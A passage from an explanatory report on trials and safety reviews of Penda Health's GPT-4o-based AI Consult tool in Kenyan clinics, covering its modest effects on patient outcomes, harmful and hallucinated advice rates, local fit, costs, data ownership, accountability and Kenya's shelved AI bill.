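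The only significant difference was that clinicians with the tool classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes. The researchers suggest that the tool helped clinicians recognize that some of these patients already had the disease, which would move them out of the "at risk" category. The published counts don't obviously support this. Clinicians with the tool classed 131 fewer patients as at risk, but the number diagnosed with diabetes was almost the same, 32 with the tool and 33 without it. The explanation could still hold if those counts leave out people with older diagnoses. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

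A study in Nigeria suggests why notes might improve more than care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians at the clinics, who did not know which plans had been revised, saw little or no improvement. Nobody at Penda compared the judgments of physicians reading notes with those of physicians at the clinics.

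In the notes to *Universal Medical Intelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health research, the host credits the OpenAI–Penda study with "a statistically significant improvement in outcomes" for patients. This is wrong, since only the grades improved significantly.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial to assess whether the advice was good and whether the clinician acted on it. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly safe and appropriate in 424, neutral in 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31, and plainly unsafe and inappropriate in 11.

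Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. At least 634 of the other 716 choices involved advice that the panel had rated as good, even if every poor or neutral alert led to an unjustified choice. In most of these cases, the clinician should presumably have followed more of the advice, though some clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not write down.

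Visit times also suggest that clinicians spent little time on the alerts. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, though a statistical test detected very slightly longer visits with the tool. In the OpenAI–Penda study, clinicians with the tool had taken more than three minutes longer than those without it. By the time of the trial, clinicians may have become quicker at handling alerts, or they may have paid them less attention once the coaching stopped. In a survey of 826 patients, satisfaction was the same in both groups, and 95% said the visit had been the right length.

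### Four cents a patient

Running the model cost an average of US$0.04 per patient. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was US$0.15 per patient lower with the tool (confidence interval US$0.04 to US$0.25). On those figures, the savings on antibiotics would cover the cost of running the model, though only barely at the low end of the interval.

The antibiotic saving is a post hoc finding, which the researchers decided to look for after the trial was under way. They compared several categories of medicine and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the finding needs confirming. The source of the saving is also unclear, because clinicians with the tool did not prescribe antibiotics significantly less often for fever. The University of Birmingham attributes the saving to "more cost-conscious prescribing choices", but the trial report gives cheaper antibiotics only as one possible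 explanation.

The four cents do not include the cost of building and maintaining the software or training staff. Penda and its software supplier offer outside researchers a demonstration copy for a US$700 set-up fee and up to US$500 a month in hosting, which gives some idea of these other costs. The saving may also go to patients and their insurers, who pay for the antibiotics, rather than to Penda, which pays for the model.

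### No benefit, or one the trial missed

The trial was designed to test whether AI Consult halves treatment failure, and its results suggest that an effect that large is unlikely. A halving would be an odds ratio of about 0.5, which is just outside the confidence interval. A reduction of a tenth or a quarter remains possible, as does no effect.

There are good reasons to expect little or no effect within two weeks. Most of these patients had common illnesses that get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, a co-author at the University of Birmingham, made this point in the university's statement, saying that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning might change outcomes only slightly. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. For example, treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, but the trial found no improvement in blood pressure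 treatment either.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that there was less room for improvement because Penda's care was already good. Penda audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. The error rates of early 2025 still left plenty of room for better decisions, but there was much less room to reduce treatment failures.

The effect was probably also smaller because clinicians could ignore the advice, and they often followed only part of it. Clinicians elsewhere would also be free to ignore the tool, so this is hardly a flaw in the trial. The result therefore applies to AI Consult without a campaign to get clinicians to use it. Coaching like Penda's in March might produce a larger effect on patients, but nobody has tested that.

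Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could pass on what they learned, which could hide a real effect. One clinician in the survey by Korom and colleagues had already noticed better notes having "a ripple effect on non users of AI." A configuration error also temporarily gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool, though this affected only 45 visits.

Earlier use of the tool may have mattered more. All of Penda's clinics had AI Consult v1 from February 2024, and 57 clinicians had v2 until 18 April 2025. If the new random assignment ignored which clinicians had used v2, about half of the control group would have just used it for 11 weeks. Korom and colleagues believed these clinicians had learned from the tool, and they would not have forgotten what they learned in four days. Neither Agweyu and colleagues nor PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians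 versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a public summary of the trial's protocol, mentions earlier use by the control group. The trial may therefore have partly compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who had recently lost access to it.

All this makes it plausible that the tool helps patients more than the trial could show, but it is not evidence that the tool does, and the researchers' measurements of specific care give little reason to think so. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the study, told NPR that it was important because it went beyond simulated tests of AI. He was most excited by the possibility that AI could save clinicians enough time to see more patients, which the trial had not examined.

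## Harmful advice, local fit and accountability: the wider criticism

The best evidence of bad advice from AI Consult concerns v1, the version in which clinicians pressed a button for help. For their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues had 30 Kenyan physicians read the records of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had used v1. The physicians thought 86% of the replies were helpful, but they found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%) and rated the concern as major in 37 and minor in 78.

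### Bad advice and who followed it

In 54 of the 115 replies, the physicians objected to a medicine. In 37, the model had left out an important diagnosis. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice in their final notes in 67 visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In one of these visits, the clinician prescribed an antibiotic that the physicians judged inappropriate.

The advice also corrected mistakes. One clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman, then added anaemia after the reply pointed to her abnormal blood count. In 118 visits, the advice removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes. Agweyu and colleagues were worried by how selectively clinicians responded. By their count, clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice.

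Those two percentages are not quite comparable. When the researchers reviewed the major concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician adopts that kind of bad advice by doing nothing, but has to rewrite the plan, and perhaps explain the change to the patient, to adopt good advice. Someone who ignored every reply would therefore seem to accept some of the harmful advice and none of the beneficial advice. The 22% also seems to include visits in which the tool gave no useful guidance about the risk. Excluding those leaves 118 visits in which the risk fell and 362 in which the clinician carried on despite helpful guidance, which gives 25%.

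Endorsing a mistake is still a serious failure in a safety check, because the clinician may take it as confirmation. The green tick in v2 makes such endorsements more visible. Physicians in the OpenAI–Penda study found a treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended green.

Penda's own audit of v1 had been much more favourable. Its quality team rated none of the replies in 100 random cases as harmful, and Korom and colleagues write that this helped give Penda the confidence to develop the tool further. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, the probability of finding none among the 99 the team could judge would be 0.922⁹⁹, or about 1 in 3,000. If the team had in effect looked only for what the physicians later called major concerns, which affected 2.5% of replies, the probability would be about 8%.

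The reviews also covered different material. Agweyu and colleagues' physicians read only the long "comprehensive" replies, which have more room for a bad suggestion. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians chose the prompt for these replies in 15% of their uses of v1, and the one-paragraph summary in 61%. The rate for v1 as a whole could therefore be lower than 7.8%. But Penda's team was assessing its own organization's work.

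Agweyu and colleagues give several reasons not to treat the 7.8% as an injury rate. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the 115 visits and found no patient harmed as a result, although the team would have missed any harm that never reached Penda's records. One physician raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, even though nobody on the panel read more than 120 records. Many of the major concerns were judgement calls, and only a tenth of all records had a second reader.

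Penda was closely involved in this study too. Three of the study's ten authors, Korom, Kiptinness and Najib Adan, work at Penda, and its human resources department recruited the physicians. Korom and Kiptinness also helped write the reference answers used to check the physicians' scoring. Penda had an interest in a low figure, so its involvement gives little reason to think 7.8% is too high.

Nobody has reviewed v2's advice in the same way. The panel in the randomized trial rated 42 of 1,000 red alerts as somewhat or plainly unsafe, but a red alert is much shorter than a comprehensive consultation, so the lower rate doesn't show that v2 is safer.

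### Advice that fits a Kenyan clinic

Language models learn mostly from text produced in rich countries, and critics have long warned that their advice may not suit the diseases, medicines and equipment of poorer ones. Some of v1's mistakes were of this kind. The physicians found hallucinations, meaning fabricated or clinically inaccurate statements, in 50 replies. In one, the model took "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean "female genital circumcision". In others, it misread measurements, for example by flagging an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal. Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where thinner air lowers the normal reading.

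The model also suggested tests that the clinics could not do and medicines that were not on local lists. Clinicians described similar problems to Obong'o and colleagues, and said the model's advice on rehydration and diabetes sometimes differed from Kenyan protocols.

The physicians rated 1,455 of the 1,469 replies, or 99%, as fully or mostly in line with local guidelines. But these must include at least 101 of the 115 replies with harmful advice, because only 14 replies were rated lower. A reply can follow the guidelines in general and still recommend one wrong drug. The physicians also found that just seven replies handled the patient's circumstances or the clinic's resources badly, but in 78% of visits the notes included no constraint that the model needed to take into account.

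Agweyu and colleagues argue that even rare mismatches matter, because clinicians who see a few stop trusting the tool and then ignore its good advice. Penda has since written local guidance into the v2 prompts, but in the survey at the end of the OpenAI–Penda study, one clinician still asked for locally available drugs to be included, and another wanted Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies.

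Better models might solve part of the problem. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models available in mid-2025 with 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by nurses in three counties. Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had produced them. For alignment with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. For attention to regional, cultural and resource-related factors, the doctors averaged 4.33 and OpenAI's o3, the best of the models, averaged 4.86.

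The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because more than half had under a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand in a workshop, typically in 10 to 15 minutes. It still suggests that a general model can contain a good deal of information about Kenyan practice. But a model can't take account of a drug shortage at a particular clinic unless someone gives it that information, and written cases don't test that.

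### Clinics without Penda's resources

Penda's clinics have computers, laboratories, reliable supplies and a team that audits care. Obong'o and colleagues state that these clinics are not representative of most facilities in Kenya. Even at Penda, clinicians complained that the tool stalled when the network failed. A clinic that keeps its notes on paper could not use AI Consult, because the software needs typed notes, test results and prescriptions to check.

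Time could be as big an obstacle as equipment. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, write that a rural nurse might treat more than 70 patients a day. At the trial's median of 11 minutes per visit, 70 patients would take almost 13 hours. A nurse that busy would probably type very little, so the model would have little to check and many missing details to flag.

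Advice is also useful only if the clinician can act on it. A red alert about a missing oxygen reading does not help in a clinic without an oximeter, and advice to refer a patient helps only if the patient can reach a hospital. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues credit Penda's supplies, referral network and training with enabling clinicians to follow the tool's suggestions.

Agweyu and colleagues counter in the trial report that clinics with worse care have more to gain. This is plausible, but the shortages that cause bad care can also stop a clinician from correcting it. Nobody has tested AI Consult in a rural or public clinic, so it is unclear whether its effect there would be larger or smaller than at Penda. The answer matters because Mateen of PATH hopes to take the tool to other countries.

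The price of the model is unlikely to be the main barrier. The comprehensive v1 replies in the safety review cost about half a US cent per visit, compared with four cents for v2. Agweyu and colleagues cite research estimating that people in low-resource settings would pay 20 to 50 cents for a rapid malaria test. A public clinic that still uses paper records would first have to pay for computers, connections, record software and support.

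### Learning from the tool or leaning on it

Another worry is that clinicians who always have a second opinion will lose the ability to manage without one. Agweyu and colleagues raise this in the trial report and cite an observational study of possible skill loss among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies.

At Penda, the available evidence suggests that clinicians learn from the tool. Clinicians with v2 triggered fewer red alerts on the first check as the OpenAI–Penda study went on, and eight of the staff whom Obong'o and colleagues interviewed about v1 described it as useful for learning. The design of v2 may also help, because clinicians have to think the case through and enter a decision before it comments. Clinicians also overruled many alerts in the trial, which suggests that they did not simply follow the software's advice.

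But all these observations come from clinicians who still had the tool. Dependence would show when they lost it, for example during a network failure or after moving to another employer. Obong'o and colleagues did not study this and note that there is little research on what happens to care when such a tool is withdrawn. They also report that some clinicians spent less time seeking second opinions from colleagues. This saves time, but those conversations also help less experienced clinicians learn and help colleagues notice who is struggling.

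Penda could find out by putting experienced users into shadow mode for a few weeks and checking whether their first drafts would trigger more red alerts than before. The trial may already contain relevant data, because some clinicians in its control group had probably used v2 until a few days earlier. Comparing them with colleagues who had never had v2 would give some idea of whether the lessons lasted.

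### Okumu's three questions

Nicholas Okumu, the Kenyan surgeon who warned against "premature celebration", thinks medical AI could help bring better care to African clinics, but he believes that announcing success before the evidence is complete puts that potential at risk. His warning appeared in March 2026, nine days after the safety review and three months before the trial results. The trial found no significant benefit to patients, which supported his caution.

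Two months later, in *The 3-question test African health AI fails quite often*, Okumu (2026) described a foreign transcription tool that produced confident-sounding nonsense when a mother switched between Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi slang. He proposed asking of any health AI sold in Africa who designed it, who owns the data and who is accountable when it fails. The article does not discuss AI Consult, but the questions apply well to it.

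Okumu wants an African clinician, frontline health worker or patient advocate involved in the design from the first week. AI Consult does well by this standard, because Penda's clinical team in Nairobi wrote the specifications and adjusted the alerts in response to clinical officers' feedback. The team had no such control over GPT-4o itself. Patients seem to have had little part in the design.

**Data ownership.** Okumu objects to arrangements in which patient data leave the continent and African institutions do not get equal rights to the resulting model. Each AI Consult check sends part of a Kenyan patient's record to a model run by OpenAI, an American company. Penda did not train its own model on these records, so the main issue is whether OpenAI may keep or reuse them. The study reports do not give the contract terms on this.

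To protect privacy, records are meant to reach the model without identifiers. The trial's researchers told patients that clinicians would be using AI, while for the OpenAI–Penda study, Penda relied on its general consent form. Penda's data team searched the clinicians' free-text notes, found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000, and removed them from the research data. At 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 200 notes with possible identifiers. It is unclear whether anything catches these identifiers before a live note goes to the model.

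Outside researchers can ask for the trial's de-identified data, and the trial team has promised to put them in a public repository within a year of publication. Until then, PATH's research office and a Kenyan ethics committee review each request. PATH, an American nonprofit, therefore has a say in who studies these Kenyan records.

In the trial, the treating clinician kept full responsibility for decisions about the patient. Okumu objects most to this arrangement. He writes that "the governance is a fiction" if only the local clinician answers for a failure.

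There is a case for leaving the decision with the clinician, who can examine the patient while the model has only the notes. But a clinician who follows a bad alert is responsible for the result, and one who overrules a good alert leaves a record of the warning. Brey and colleagues, two of whom work for the Gates Foundation, which paid for the trial, warn that AI introduced without training, supervision and clear accountability can shift liability onto health workers who are already under strain. Penda does provide training, and staff can raise problems through its safety reporting system. Neither settles how Penda, its software supplier and OpenAI would share the blame if bad advice injured someone.

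### No device regulator and no AI law

Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which oversees medical devices, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the trial team did not need the special permission that some countries require for testing an unapproved device. An ethics committee, two county governments and the national research commission authorized the trial, and an independent board monitored its safety. The authorization covered the research, but Penda has continued to use the tool since.

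The software can change after a study ends. In the safety review, Agweyu and colleagues point out that companies often update their models and that performance can drift. They recommend continuous monitoring, like tracking a drug's side effects after it goes on sale, but doubt that developers will accept the extra work unless the law requires it. Published accounts of AI Consult disagree on which version of GPT-4o the clinics used. AI Consult had no device approval, and Okumu told NPR that approved AI can still cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active."

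A proposed law might have filled the gap. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest: The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), Senator Karen Nyamu's bill had its first reading on 2 April. It would sort AI systems into four risk levels, partly following the European Union's AI Act. Capital FM Kenya's *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026) lists healthcare among the sectors whose high-risk systems would face the heaviest duties. AI Consult would probably have counted as high-risk. A new AI Commissioner could have registered and audited systems and investigated complaints.

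In October the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee thought the bill's penalties and compliance rules would drive local developers out of a young industry. Fines could reach 5 million Kenyan shillings (about US$38,000) or a percentage of turnover, and some offences carried up to two years in prison. Ngugi considered the concern reasonable because many Kenyan AI companies are small and have little money for lawyers. A clinic network that builds its own tool could face the same costs.

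*Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national AI policy. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 provides some protection when decisions are automated, but this may not apply to AI Consult because a clinician makes the final decision. For now, it is largely up to Penda how closely anyone checks the tool's advice in routine use.
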